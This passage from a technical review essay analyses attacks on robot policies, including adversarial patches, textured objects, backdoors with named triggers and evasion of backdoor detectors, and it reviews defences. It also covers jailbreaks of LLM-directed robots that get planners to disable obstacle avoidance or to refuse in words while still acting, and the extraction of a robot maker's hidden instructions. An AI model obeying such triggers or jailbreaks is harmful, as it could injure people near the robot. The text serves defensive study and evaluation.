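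They treat the policies as black boxes, on the grounds that gradients aren't accessible in policies that generate actions by diffusion. This isn't true of π0, since Tae and Lee computed gradients through it, but it makes the attack relevant to robots whose weights are secret. The method nudges every colour value in the texture $P$ up or down at random, runs the robot in simulation with that change and with its exact opposite, and compares the results:

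$$\nabla_P\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\mathcal{L}(P+c\Delta)-\mathcal{L}(P-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta^{-1}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the random pattern of increases and decreases, and $c$ is their size. One comparison gives very little information about each of the 49,152 colour values, so the method needs many rounds. Optimisation took about a week on one data-centre processor.

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ combines terms for deviation from the normal path, task failure, sharp changes of direction and texture smoothness. The first two have the wrong sign in the published formula, because they grow as the attack improves and the method minimises the loss. The code presumably subtracts them.

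On 13 simulated tasks with a clear table, the ball lowered average success by 32.3 percentage points for RDT, an open diffusion policy for two-armed robots, and by 39.9 points for π0. With random lighting and clutter, the drops were similar, at 31.2 and 33.8 points, but success fell from only about 35% to about 2%.

Yang and colleagues didn't test a plain ball, but their simulations suggest it would have done much less damage. When they optimised the texture only for sharp changes of direction, the drops on the clear table were 8.2 and 11.6 points. A plain ball should cause drops no larger than these.

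The drops shrank to 15.8 points for RDT and 18.6 for π0 when only one of the robot's three cameras could see the ball. The wrist cameras were more vulnerable than the overhead camera.

The method apparently optimises the ball on the same two policies and 13 tasks used to test it. "Universal" therefore means that one ball works across all of these, but the tests don't show whether it would affect a new task or a different policy.

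#### What the 81.4% and 82.2% measure

For the physical trials, Yang and colleagues made the ball with a 3D printer and tried it on five of the tasks. They write that the success rates of RDT and π0 dropped by 81.4% and 82.2% "compared to simulation", which is easy to misread. Their table shows that these are transfer rates:

$$\text{transfer rate}=\frac{\text{drop in success on the real robot}}{\text{drop in success in simulation}}$$

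On the roller-grabbing task, RDT's success rate fell from 55% to 23% on the real robot and from 72% to 33% in simulation. The transfer rate is the real drop divided by the simulated drop, 32/39, or 82.1%. Success fell by an average of 25.6 points for RDT and 31.8 for π0. The comparison uses only the simulated tasks with a clear table.

The transfer rate understates the attack's effect on the real robots, because they succeeded less often than the simulated ones even without the attack. Relative to normal success, the attack was at least as effective on the real robots as in simulation. It reduced RDT's success by 59% on the real robot, compared with 54% on the same five tasks in simulation. For π0, the reductions were 53% and 51%.

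However, the similarities between these figures are a reason for caution. All ten transfer rates, one for each task and policy, lie between 79.3% and 84.1%. Yang and colleagues don't state how many physical trials they ran, but even with 100 per condition, sampling error would typically move each rate by 13 to 25 points. Starting the clean and attacked trials from identical positions would reduce this only somewhat. Such close agreement is hard to explain without knowing the number of trials, and an independent repeat would be valuable.

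### Picking up the knife

Huang and colleagues tested the most demanding goal, which is to make the arm pick up a knife when the user asks for a carrot. TRAP tries to do this by moving GraspVLA's planning box from the carrot to the knife.

A 20-centimetre patch lying uncovered on the table changed the model's plan for at least one step in 13 of 15 trials, but the arm picked up the knife in only 5. The patch's effect often didn't last long enough for the arm to complete the pickup.

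The failures had two main causes. When the arm made a large movement, the image no longer resembled those the researchers had used to compute the patch. In other cases, the model drew its box around the patch instead of the knife. Huang and colleagues suggest that the patch's pattern had come to resemble the green knife, so the model directed its plan at the patch.

They then used the patch as a tablecloth, with objects standing on it. The version they optimised pixel by pixel worked in 19 of 50 trials. They made a less conspicuous version by optimising the weights of a small image-generating network whose output is the patch, since such networks tend to produce smooth, coherent patterns. This version worked in 17 of 50 trials.

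Huang and colleagues conclude that the smoother patch largely preserves the attack's effectiveness. The two results are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a large loss of effectiveness, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 22 points in favour of the conspicuous patch to 14 points in favour of the smoother one.

The tablecloth results seem to contradict the simulations, in which covering a small part of the patch almost stopped the attack on GraspVLA. But the tablecloth measured 57 by 43 centimetres, about six times the area of the bare-table patch, so the objects probably hid a smaller share of it. The rise from 5 of 15 to 19 of 50 doesn't show that the attack tolerates occlusion, because the patch size and the amount of cover both changed.

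These trials have no baseline without the patch. This matters less than it would for an untargeted attack, because GraspVLA almost never did the attacker's task by accident in simulation. A baseline would still help interpret the trials in which the arm didn't do the attacker's task, where it might have picked up the carrot or nothing.

### How much effect survives outside the simulator

| Attack | Measure | Simulation | Physical robot |
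|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy patch | Failure rate | 100% | Over 43% |
| Partially observable patch (30 frames in simulation) | Failure rate | 81.0% | 88% and 92% |
| Textured ball, RDT | Share of normal success lost | 54% | 59% |
| Textured ball, π0 | Share of normal success lost | 51% | 53% |
| TRAP on GraspVLA | Attacker's task completed | 75.8% | 33%, 38% and 34% |

Two of the four attacks were less than half as effective on a physical robot as in simulation, and the other two were at least as effective, so readers can't apply the same correction to every simulated result.

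The attacker's goal probably explains part of the difference. A real arm often fails even without an attack, and those failures count as successes for an attacker who only wants the task to fail. On the ROKAE arm, the normal failure rate would account for about a third of the failures under attack on the bottle task and nearly half on the tiger task. TRAP has to control the arm through a whole grasp, so the arm's own mistakes can ruin the attack as well as the user's task.

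The set-up also matters. The partially observable patch faced the camera on its own support, while TRAP's patch lay flat on the table, where the camera saw it at an angle. But the discrepancy patch was also meant only to cause failure, and it lost more than half its effect. The trials used different robots, tasks and placements, so they can't show which attack is strongest. A fair ranking would require testing all of the patches, and a blank one, with the same robot.

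Backdoors largely avoid this problem when the attacker trains on recordings from the robot the victim will use. For example, a single trigger word made a poisoned SmolVLA fail all 90 attempts on a physical arm. The model receives that word as the same text everywhere, without it passing through a printer or camera.

### Failed tasks and injuries

The trials on physical robots measured much less serious outcomes than the papers describe. Yang and colleagues warn of "catastrophic failures", and Huang and colleagues introduce TRAP with the example of a robot that hands someone a knife instead of an apple. GraspVLA is built for grasping, so a successful attack ended when the robot gripped the knife, without handing it to anyone.

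For their physical trials, the papers on the partially observable patch, the ball and TRAP report whether the robot did the user's task or the attacker's, while the DURA paper only shows pictures of the arm's movements. None of the four reports contact forces, collisions or injury risk in these trials.

The paper on the ROKAE trials includes pictures of the robot handling objects incorrectly, but it doesn't classify the 90 failures under attack by what the arm did. Recordings of the trials would be enough to distinguish missed grasps from dropped objects and collisions.

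## Tests of defences against patches and backdoors

Defenders can audit the training data, repair the checkpoint, clean the camera image, monitor the policy while it runs, or limit the robot's movements whatever the policy outputs. Liu and colleagues found that defence research concentrates especially on checking actions and protecting the robot at run time.

Only the people who train a policy can audit its data. Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint never sees the recordings and has to rely on the other four defences.

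### Repairing the checkpoint

A user with a clean copy of the base model can look for parts of the downloaded one that have changed suspiciously. Fu and colleagues tested weight auditing, which ranks a model's modules by how far they have moved from the clean version and resets the top 20%. They score what is left of the attack by comparing the defended robot's success rates without and with the trigger:

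$$\mathrm{ASR} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{SR_{w/o}-SR_{w}}{SR_{w/o}}\right)$$

Weight auditing did almost nothing against BadVLA. Against INFUSE, it raised the success rate with the trigger present from zero to 77.2% on Spatial tasks and 61.4% on Object tasks, but only to 15.0% on Long tasks and 1.0% on Goal tasks. Without the trigger, the repaired models succeeded 89% to 98% of the time in all four task groups, so a user who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell which repairs had worked.

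Pruning, which removes suspicious units from the network, stopped the policy from working. One pruned INFUSE model failed all 500 runs without the trigger and all 500 with it. Its ASR under the formula would be zero, the same as for a perfect defence, so Fu and colleagues left pruning out of their main comparison.

A repair described in *TMT* (2026) retrains the policy on its own good behaviour. A frozen copy of the backdoored policy, the teacher, controls the robot in a scene without the trigger. The same actions are replayed in a matching scene with the trigger, which gives pairs of pictures $o$ and $\tilde{o}$. A second copy, the student, then learns to produce the teacher's normal action for both:

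$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\pi_{\text{student}}(o,u)-\pi_{\text{teacher}}(o,u)\|^2+\|\pi_{\text{student}}(\tilde{o},u)-\pi_{\text{teacher}}(o,u)\|^2\right]$$

Here $u$ is the instruction. The developers tested this on LIBERO's Long tasks with BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA. DropVLA is a backdoor that opens the gripper when the word "carefully" and a red dot appear together.

| Backdoor | Success without trigger, before and after | Success with trigger, before and after |
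|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% → 91.8% | 0% → 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% → 94.6% | 0.4% → 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% → 94.4% | 0% → 95.5% |

The developers call these results preliminary. The main limitation is that a defender has to know the trigger to build the second scene. The results also don't show whether the student would ignore a different trigger hidden in the same policy.

### Training the vision encoder to ignore patches

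A patch works on a checkpoint that has no backdoor to remove, but a developer can try to make the model less sensitive to patches. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new patch attack, EDPA, and a defence.

EDPA uses only the encoder's parameters. It moves the features of the picture away from their normal values and changes how closely they match the words of the instruction, much as VLA-Fool's joint attack does:

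$$\delta^* = \arg\max_\delta\ \mathbb{E}\left[0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{picture}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}\right]$$

A "model-agnostic" attacker can ignore the language backbone and the action head but still needs an encoder close to the victim's. Patches computed on π0's own encoder raised its average failure rate from 14.7% to 46.1%. Patches from the base version of the model raised it only to 23.9%, compared with 19.4% for random noise.

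For the defence, Xu and colleagues train the encoder $E$ on pictures with and without EDPA patches. Its features should match what the original encoder $E_0$ produces for the clean picture $v$ in both cases:

$$\min_E\ \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|^2\right]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means pasting the patch into the picture. They use patches from every stage of the optimisation, and restart from random noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder doesn't just memorise one pattern. The rest of the policy stays as it was. These are OpenVLA's failure rates, averaged over the four LIBERO groups:

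| Patch | Original encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Discrepancy | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| Direction | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |

The training removed nearly all of the harm from random noise and barely reduced normal performance. It helped much less against the optimised patches. OpenVLA still failed about two-thirds of its tasks, and 91.2% of the Long tasks, under EDPA, the attack it had trained against. It improved least against the discrepancy patch, which targets the policy's actions rather than its visual features.

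### Cleaning the picture

Compressing or blurring every picture is cheap and requires no knowledge of the attack, but it has achieved very little:

- In Fu and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression and added noise were as useless against INFUSE as against BadVLA. The noise did lower the BadVLA model's normal success on Long tasks from 94.0% to 85.0%.
- In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, compression helped about as little as blur, lowering the average failure rate by less than two points.
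- Han and colleagues found that their natural-looking patches still made OpenVLA fail 90% of the time under the heaviest compression they tried, and π0-FAST every time. Some of the OpenVLA failures may have come from the compression itself.
- In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues added random noise to the pictures, and BackdoorVLA still completed the attacker's task in 75.6% of runs, about as often as without a defence. Having a language model screen the instructions for trigger phrases lowered this to 54.7%.

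This isn't surprising for backdoors with visible triggers. A red mug is still recognisable in a badly compressed photograph.

Other defences try to find the patch and act only on it. *RECLAIM* (2026) uses the policy's attention to guide the search, and reports 77% less decision time than an accelerated version of PAD, an earlier patch defence. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) switches off a feature inside the network that is associated with patches. This improved success on Long tasks with an intermittent discrepancy patch, but only if the feature stayed on when the patch was absent. Switching it off permanently made the policy substantially worse, so the method depends on knowing when an attack is happening.

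### Finding a trigger and painting over it

Fu and colleagues' own defence, TrustVLA, monitors a policy's uncertainty to detect when a visual trigger has activated a backdoor. It assumes that the user can see the model's internal states but knows nothing about the trigger. For each part of the picture and each layer, it passes the internal features through the model's output layer, as if the model were about to predict a token. If $z_k$ is the resulting score for token $k$ and $V$ is the number of possible tokens, the uncertainty is

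$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{V}{\sum_k e^{z_k}+2V}$$

The uncertainty is close to one half when the model has little evidence for any token, and falls towards zero as evidence accumulates. In a normal picture, it varies between regions. Fu and colleagues found that both BadVLA and INFUSE triggers made it nearly uniform in the late layers. They suggest that the trigger adds the same strong signal everywhere, which masks the differences between regions.

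The defence works like this:

1. Before deployment, the user runs the policy on a small set of clean episodes. TrustVLA combines several measures of uncertainty into one risk score and sets an alarm threshold just above its normal range.
2. While the robot works, TrustVLA scores each picture. If the score is normal, the policy acts as usual.
3. If the score is too high, TrustVLA lists small regions that attract unusually strong attention in the late layers, compared with their average over all layers.
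4. It hides each candidate region in turn and recalculates the score. A region counts as the likely trigger only if hiding it brings the score back to normal. It can cover at most 16 of the picture's 256 squares.
5. TrustVLA fills in the chosen region to match its surroundings, and the policy acts on the repaired picture.
6. If no region passes the test, the system falls back on a fail-safe response, such as stopping.

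The fourth step matters because harmless objects also attract attention. When Fu and colleagues chose the region by attention alone, the robot succeeded in 74.0% of triggered BadVLA runs, compared with 88.4% with the full method.

In the main experiments on OpenVLA, each attack had 2,000 runs with the trigger and 2,000 without:

| | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered runs detected | 99.5% | 100% |
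| False alarms in clean runs | 0 | 0 |
| Success with trigger, no defence | 0% | 0% |
| Success with trigger, TrustVLA | 84.0–97.6% | 86.6–97.4% |
| Success without trigger, TrustVLA | 92.8–99.0% | 92.4–98.0% |

Detection was nearly perfect, so most of the lost performance came from repairing the wrong region. When the researchers gave the system the location of BadVLA's trigger, average success rose from 90.2% to 96.1%.

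The policy takes about 107 milliseconds to choose an action. Monitoring adds 6 to 21 milliseconds in clean runs, and the whole defence adds an average of 16 to 50 milliseconds in triggered runs. Some pauses are longer than that average because the search for a region ran on only 3% to 8% of calls. If monitoring takes the same time in both kinds of run, each search took roughly 0.4 seconds. That delay is probably acceptable for slow tasks such as moving a bowl, but not for fast ones such as catching it.

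Fu and colleagues also tested TrustVLA on a physical arm running a π0.5 policy with the BadVLA backdoor, using a purple block as the trigger. Without the trigger, the arm put strawberries in a bowl in 17 of 30 runs and stacked blocks in 28 of 30. The trigger cut success to 1 of 30 on each task. TrustVLA raised it to 15 and 24, recovering most of the loss. Planting the backdoor had already lowered success on the strawberry task from 26 of 30 to 17, and TrustVLA can't reverse that.

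### Detecting a backdoor on an unfamiliar task

A detector that has learned normal behaviour may raise an alarm whenever the robot does something new. To check for this, TMT's developers trained their detector only on the backdoored policy's trigger-free runs of three Long tasks, then tested it on the other seven.

TMT has two parts. One learns what the image and word vectors entering the language backbone normally look like, given those from the previous step. It trains a network $f$ in much the same way as a flow-matching policy, by blending the normal vectors $X$ with noise and predicting the noise minus $X$. With no noise in the blend, the best prediction is $-X$, so the sum of $X$ and the prediction should be close to zero for familiar inputs. If $c$ is the average of the previous step's vectors, $N$ the number of vectors and $d$ their length, the risk score is

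$$s = \frac{\|X+f(X,0;c)\|^2}{Nd}$$

The other part predicts how the features should change between two adjacent layers. If $H_\ell$ are the features at layer $\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ is a scaling constant, it tries to predict

$$\Delta_\ell=\frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

and treats a large error as suspicious. An unusually high score from either part raises the alarm.

The developers also tested their own adaptation of TrustVLA. Each cell below gives the share of triggered runs detected, followed by the share of clean runs with a false alarm.

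| Backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT | TMT, unfamiliar tasks | TrustVLA, unfamiliar tasks | TMT, all tasks in training | TrustVLA, all tasks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 1.6% | 100% / 0.2% |
| GoBA | 83.4% / 8.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 95.4% / 0.6% | 18.6% / 22.2% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% / 0% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 100% / 1.3% | 10.0% / 21.9% |

TrustVLA's near-perfect results evidently don't extend to every backdoor. It missed most GoBA and DropVLA runs even when its training covered all the tasks, so unfamiliar tasks aren't the main reason. GoBA makes the arm pick up and move an object competently, which may look much more like normal work than an arm that has strayed off course. A rival method's developers ran this comparison post hoc, so an independent test would be useful.

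TMT's results on unfamiliar tasks also depend on an earlier suspicious run on a familiar task, because the system watches the pair of layers that deviated most in that run. If the first attack happened during an unfamiliar task, TMT would have only the part that checks incoming vectors, which on its own detected 0.6% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs.

A correct alarm can still come too late. On unfamiliar tasks, TMT detected GoBA almost immediately, but it detected DropVLA an average of 5.7 policy queries after the trigger appeared. By then, the gripper may have opened and dropped what it was holding. The check on incoming vectors takes only about 3.4 milliseconds, so most of the delay probably comes from waiting for enough evidence.

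On a physical arm running π0.5, TMT was trained on two tasks and tested on two others with GoBA. It detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms. A much simpler detector that uses only the robot's joint states got the same result, so these tasks may have been too easy to show the value of monitoring the network.

### False alarms and the cost of stopping

Suppose a detector never misses a trigger and raises a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes, and that one episode in 10,000 contains a trigger. In 10,000 episodes, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the share of episodes with a trigger, the chance that an alarm is real is

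$$\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}=\frac{0.0001}{0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}\approx 1\%$$

A robot that does 500 episodes a day would stop about five times a day because of false alarms. Its operators would soon expect every alarm to be false and might switch the detector off before a real attack.

TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 runs, which is better than this, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. At that rate, there would be 15 false alarms for every real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and confirming that would take roughly 30,000 clean runs without an alarm. The rate also depends on how many clean samples are used to set the threshold. When Fu and colleagues used only five, 17.2% of the other clean samples exceeded the threshold, compared with 2.5% when they used 40.

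The strength of an alarm as evidence depends heavily on the assumed rate of one trigger in 10,000 episodes. A trigger left on one robot's table affects every episode there, so ten alarms in a row from one robot are much stronger evidence of an attack than ten spread across a fleet.

Stopping mid-task also causes problems. The arm may be holding a full pot over the table or blocking a production line, and someone has to inspect the scene, put the objects back and restart the task. An attacker who only wants to stop the robot can do so by setting off the alarm. TrustVLA's repair step avoids some of these problems, because a false alarm may cause only a short pause and a slightly altered image.

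### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The standard way to test a defence is to tell the attacker how it works and let them design a new attack to defeat it. If a defence stops only older attacks, an attacker may be able to get past it just by changing the loss function.

Fu and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They retrained BadVLA with a penalty that made the measures TrustVLA monitors look the same with and without the trigger:

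$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}+\lambda\,\|\psi(x_{\text{triggered}})-\psi(x_{\text{clean}})\|^2$$

Here $\psi$ stands for those measures and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. At both strengths Fu and colleagues tried, the undefended robot still failed every triggered run, and TrustVLA detected all 50 triggered runs without any false alarms. This is encouraging, but it covers only one task group and one way to evade the detector. For example, they didn't test a penalty that spreads the trigger's influence over a larger region, which might defeat the search in the fourth step. They don't claim that TrustVLA can resist adaptive attackers.

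TMT's developers didn't test an adaptive attack. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether they computed new patches against the trained encoder or reused the old ones. If they reused them, an attacker with the new weights could probably raise the failure rate above 65.8%. Outlier detectors are also at risk. Syeda and Elmahallawy report that their backdoors cut one standard method's detection rate from 96–98% to 1–18%.

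*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tries to provide a provable defence against patches. The system covers the picture with a series of masks, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. It accepts the action chosen under one mask only if adding any second mask leaves that action about the same. If a run passes this check at every step, the robot has taken only actions consistent with those it would choose with the patch hidden, however the attacker designed the patch.

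The guarantee holds only if the patch stays within the assumed area. It doesn't ensure that the robot will finish its task, since the policy may fail even without an attack or need to see something that the mask covers. Processing many masked copies of each picture also takes time. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that a correct decision can be useless if a safety check delays it too long.

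### Limits on the robot's movements

The robot's controller can limit how hard the arm pushes, how fast it moves and where it goes, without having to recognise an attack. If these limits run separately from the policy, neither a patch nor a poisoned checkpoint can switch them off. They should prevent some of the worst outcomes of an untargeted attack, such as the arm swinging at full speed into someone standing outside its permitted area.

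An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the problem and pressing the button. If the operator takes one second to react, a gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres before the button is pressed. The stop is therefore more useful against an arm that keeps misbehaving than against a single sudden movement.

None of these limits checks whether the robot is doing the right task. DropVLA only has to open the gripper, which breaks no limit on force, speed or position, even if the robot is holding a knife. In TMT's physical trial, an aubergine on the table triggered the GoBA backdoor, and the arm picked up a knife and moved it to the middle of the workspace instead of putting a carrot in a pot. The arm could make that movement within the same limits.

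Stricter limits would prevent more harm but also more useful work. For example, keeping a robot away from a person's side of the table would stop it from stabbing anyone there, but also from handing them a cup. The studies of TrustVLA, TMT and encoder training don't show how much injury risk would remain on a robot that already has such limits.

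## Jailbreak tests on robots directed by language models

When a large language model (LLM) directs a robot, whether the robot refuses a harmful task depends partly on the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Limits on force and speed restrict only how the robot carries out a task. A jailbreak gets the model to comply with harmful requests despite its training.

### From a request to a movement

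Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) describe the usual architecture in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey of attacks and defences. The LLM acts as a planner, turning a request to put the carrot in the pot into steps such as finding the carrot, grasping it and moving it to the pot. Other software translates each step into functions that the robot supports, and a separate controller drives the motors. The robot's sensors report the result, so the planner can try again if the grasp fails.

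Unlike a chatbot jailbreak, which only has to produce harmful text, a robot jailbreak must also produce commands the robot supports, in an order that works, for movements it can make. *POEX*, another attack in the survey, addresses this problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that many jailbreaks in the same line of work produced harmful-looking plans that failed because of invented functions, logical errors or impossible movements.

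A policy such as OpenVLA has no planner of this kind and no refusals to bypass, so redirecting it with a misspelt instruction isn't a jailbreak in this sense.

### RoboPAIR on three systems

The best-known tests come from Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), who introduced an automated attack called RoboPAIR in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*. They chose systems that represent three levels of access:

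- Dolphins, an open driving model from NVIDIA that takes a short video and a written request and replies with a driving plan (white-box);
- a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner, whose instructions and functions the attacker knows (grey-box);
- a Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that takes spoken requests and apparently sends them to GPT-3.5 (black-box).

RoboPAIR adapts PAIR, an attack on chatbots in which one language model proposes prompts and another, the judge, scores how harmful the target's replies are. Against robots, PAIR often elicits stories or tutorials instead of actions, or code that calls functions the robot doesn't have. RoboPAIR therefore gives the attacking model and the judge information about the robot. It also adds another language model to score whether the commands in the reply exist in the robot's software. Two human experts also checked all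 the jailbreaks.

The researchers compared it with PAIR and three simpler methods. The first makes the harmful request directly. The second, the in-context method, follows a refusal by asking for similar movements with less of the harmful context. The third puts the direct request into a fixed template. The researchers tested each system on seven harmful tasks, trying each method five times per task.

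| Successes out of 35 | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| In-context | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| What counted as success | A dangerous plan in words | Actions that bring about the harmful task | The requested movement |

A score of 35 out of 35 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 90%, and the true rate could be even lower because the attempts repeat the same seven tasks.

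The improvement over PAIR is large, especially on the Jackal, where PAIR's failures came from misusing the planner's functions. But Robey and colleagues made both changes to PAIR at once, so the results don't show how much the checker contributed.

The in-context and template methods worked almost as well as RoboPAIR. Robey and colleagues question whether automated attacks are necessary and conclude that LLM-controlled robots are "fundamentally unaligned". The refusals of direct requests are evidence against such a broad claim. A milder explanation of the in-context result is that the planner carried out an ordinary movement command without connecting it to the harmful request it had just refused. Robey and colleagues also note that asking a robot to deliver a bomb is harmful only if the robot is carrying one.

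#### A plan, a search and a walk

The three columns are hard to compare because their definitions of success differ. Dolphins only wrote a plan that would have been dangerous if a vehicle had followed it.

The Jackal acted on its surroundings, but some of its tasks were mainly to provide information, such as finding the most harmful place for a bomb. In a published example, the robot inspected the area and the plan ended with a written answer naming a location near a person. This use of a robot's sensors is harmful, but in a different way from running into someone.

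The Go2 was the only robot on which every success required the requested movement. For the bomb task, the robot dog walked a short distance and sat down, just as it would to deliver a parcel. This shows that the planner accepted a task with that stated purpose and made the robot move, but not that the robot could carry out an attack.

More worryingly, a jailbreak got the language model to call a function that switches off the dog's obstacle avoidance. The dog would then collide with whatever was in its path. If a planner has permission to disable a safety system, that system can't protect against a jailbreak of the planner.

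#### Closed weights gave little protection

RoboPAIR only sends prompts and reads replies. It used no gradients on Dolphins, so the label "white-box" describes the access available more than the access the attack needed. Open weights let anyone run Dolphins privately, but the Jackal was just as vulnerable even though it used GPT-4o, whose weights were secret.

The researchers extracted the hidden instructions that the Go2 robot dog's maker had given its language model. They used those instructions to search for jailbreaks on a model available through OpenAI's public interface, then read the resulting prompts aloud to the robot. That model was probably the same closed model that the robot used, but they couldn't be certain of the version. They therefore repeated the search with GPT-4, and those prompts also worked in all 35 attempts.

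Huang and colleagues object in their survey that optimised jailbreaks need many queries, which is slow and costly on a robot that accepts only voice commands. The Go2 test largely avoids this by searching for jailbreaks off the robot. The objection is stronger for a robot whose planner isn't available through a public interface, though a fixed jailbreak template needs no search.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

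*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that a chatbot can't have, in which a robot refuses a harmful request aloud but still carries it out. The language model that plans the robot's actions returns a written reply for the user and a list of functions for the robot. When asked to attack someone with a knife, the model might apologise and refuse in the reply but still list the movement. The controller reads only the list, so the arm moves anyway.

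Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training focuses on ordinary language and covers code-like output less well. A developer who tested such a robot only by reading its replies would overestimate its safety. A response counts as an action refusal only if its list of functions is also empty or harmless.

They turn this mismatch into one of three attacks, called safety misalignment. Another, contextual jailbreak, gives the planner a role that fits its job as a robot but permits harm. Conceptual deception restates a harmful goal as physical steps that sound less harmful. The researchers wrote 277 malicious requests for the tests and measured how often each model produced a malicious action:

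| Planner | Direct request | Contextual jailbreak | Safety misalignment | Conceptual deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| Yi-vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (open) | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |

These rates count malicious actions regardless of what the model wrote in its reply. The safety misalignment column therefore shows how often an attack designed to exploit a mismatch between a planner's words and actions worked, not how often the planner refused in words and acted anyway.

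Ordinary chatbot jailbreaks produced malicious actions between 1% and 14% of the time, compared with 25% for direct requests, because they conflicted with the planner's role as a robot assistant. The model might accept the harmful request but reply only in words. In their survey, Huang and colleagues treat this as the main lesson of *BadRobot* and present RoboPAIR's checker as a more methodical solution to the same problem.

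Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4-turbo on robot arms with 35 requests. The arm carried out the malicious action in 68.6% of trials on average under attack, compared with 22.9% when given the requests directly. The attacks succeeded only slightly less often than in tests without a robot, probably because they pass through speech recognition as ordinary words and don't depend on a printed pattern that a camera could distort.

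LLaVA-1.5 was the only one of the five planners with open weights, and Zhang and colleagues treated it as a black box, like the others. It was less vulnerable than GPT-3.5-turbo to all three attacks. This may partly reflect weaker planning, since a model that writes unusable commands also scores as less vulnerable.

#### Comparing the reply with the action

An obvious defence is to check whether the written reply and the planned action agree. Zhang and colleagues turn both into vectors, $l_j$ for the $m$ words of the reply and $a_i$ for the $n$ parts of the action, and calculate a consistency score:

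$$c=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\cos(a_i,l_j)$$

The weights $M_{ij}$ emphasise pairs that seem related. A low score suggests that the robot is about to do something its reply doesn't describe.

On LLaVA-1.5, this cut the success rate of safety misalignment from 36% to 21%, but that of conceptual deception only from 60% to 58%. The smaller drop makes sense because a planner that has accepted the deception agrees in words and acts accordingly, so there is little inconsistency to find. The score also measures similarity of meaning, so it may miss some refusals, because a reply that declines to move the knife still has a lot in common with a command to move it.

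### A guard that never reads the request

The team behind RoboPAIR later built a defence called RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. It assumes that an attacker may have taken over the planner, and checks the resulting plan:

1. The designer writes general rules, such as not harming people.
2. A separate LLM receives these rules and the robot's current map, but not the user's request. It works out what the rules mean in this particular place.
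3. It writes the answer as constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen.
4. Ordinary software checks the planner's proposed steps against the constraints. If the plan breaks them, RoboGuard replaces it with one that doesn't.

If someone is standing in region 2, for example, one constraint might be "never go to region 2", written $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\mathrm{goto}(\text{region}_2)$. The full safety condition joins the constraints from all $n$ rules:

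$$\phi_{\text{safe}}=\phi^{(1)}\wedge\phi^{(2)}\wedge\dots\wedge\phi^{(n)}$$

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, but not that the LLM wrote the right constraints. If the LLM doesn't identify a hammer as a possible weapon, the software will approve a plan to fetch the hammer.

They tested RoboGuard with a GPT-4o planner in simulated versions of real buildings and outdoor areas, with 210 runs per attack.

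| Attack | Unsafe plans, no guard | Unsafe plans, RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without the guard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted with a view of the guard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

The guard blocked none of the safe tasks, though only ten were tested. On a physical Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without the guard and in none with it.

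In the office building, removing the separate LLM's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%. When the researchers also made the model's output more random, the share rose to 25.7%.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, it let the Jackal explore at first, then added a constraint once the robot found a person. If an adversarial patch kept the robot from recognising that person, RoboGuard would presumably never add the constraint. The strongest attacker in these tests could see the map and RoboGuard's constraints but couldn't falsify the map.

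### Newer planners and independent tests

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test. It has 90 images covering 18 kinds of harm, from collisions to secret recording. Each image comes with a harmful and a harmless goal, both feasible in the scene, so a guard that blocks everything scores badly on the harmless goals. The benchmark measures success from the planner's output, without moving a robot.

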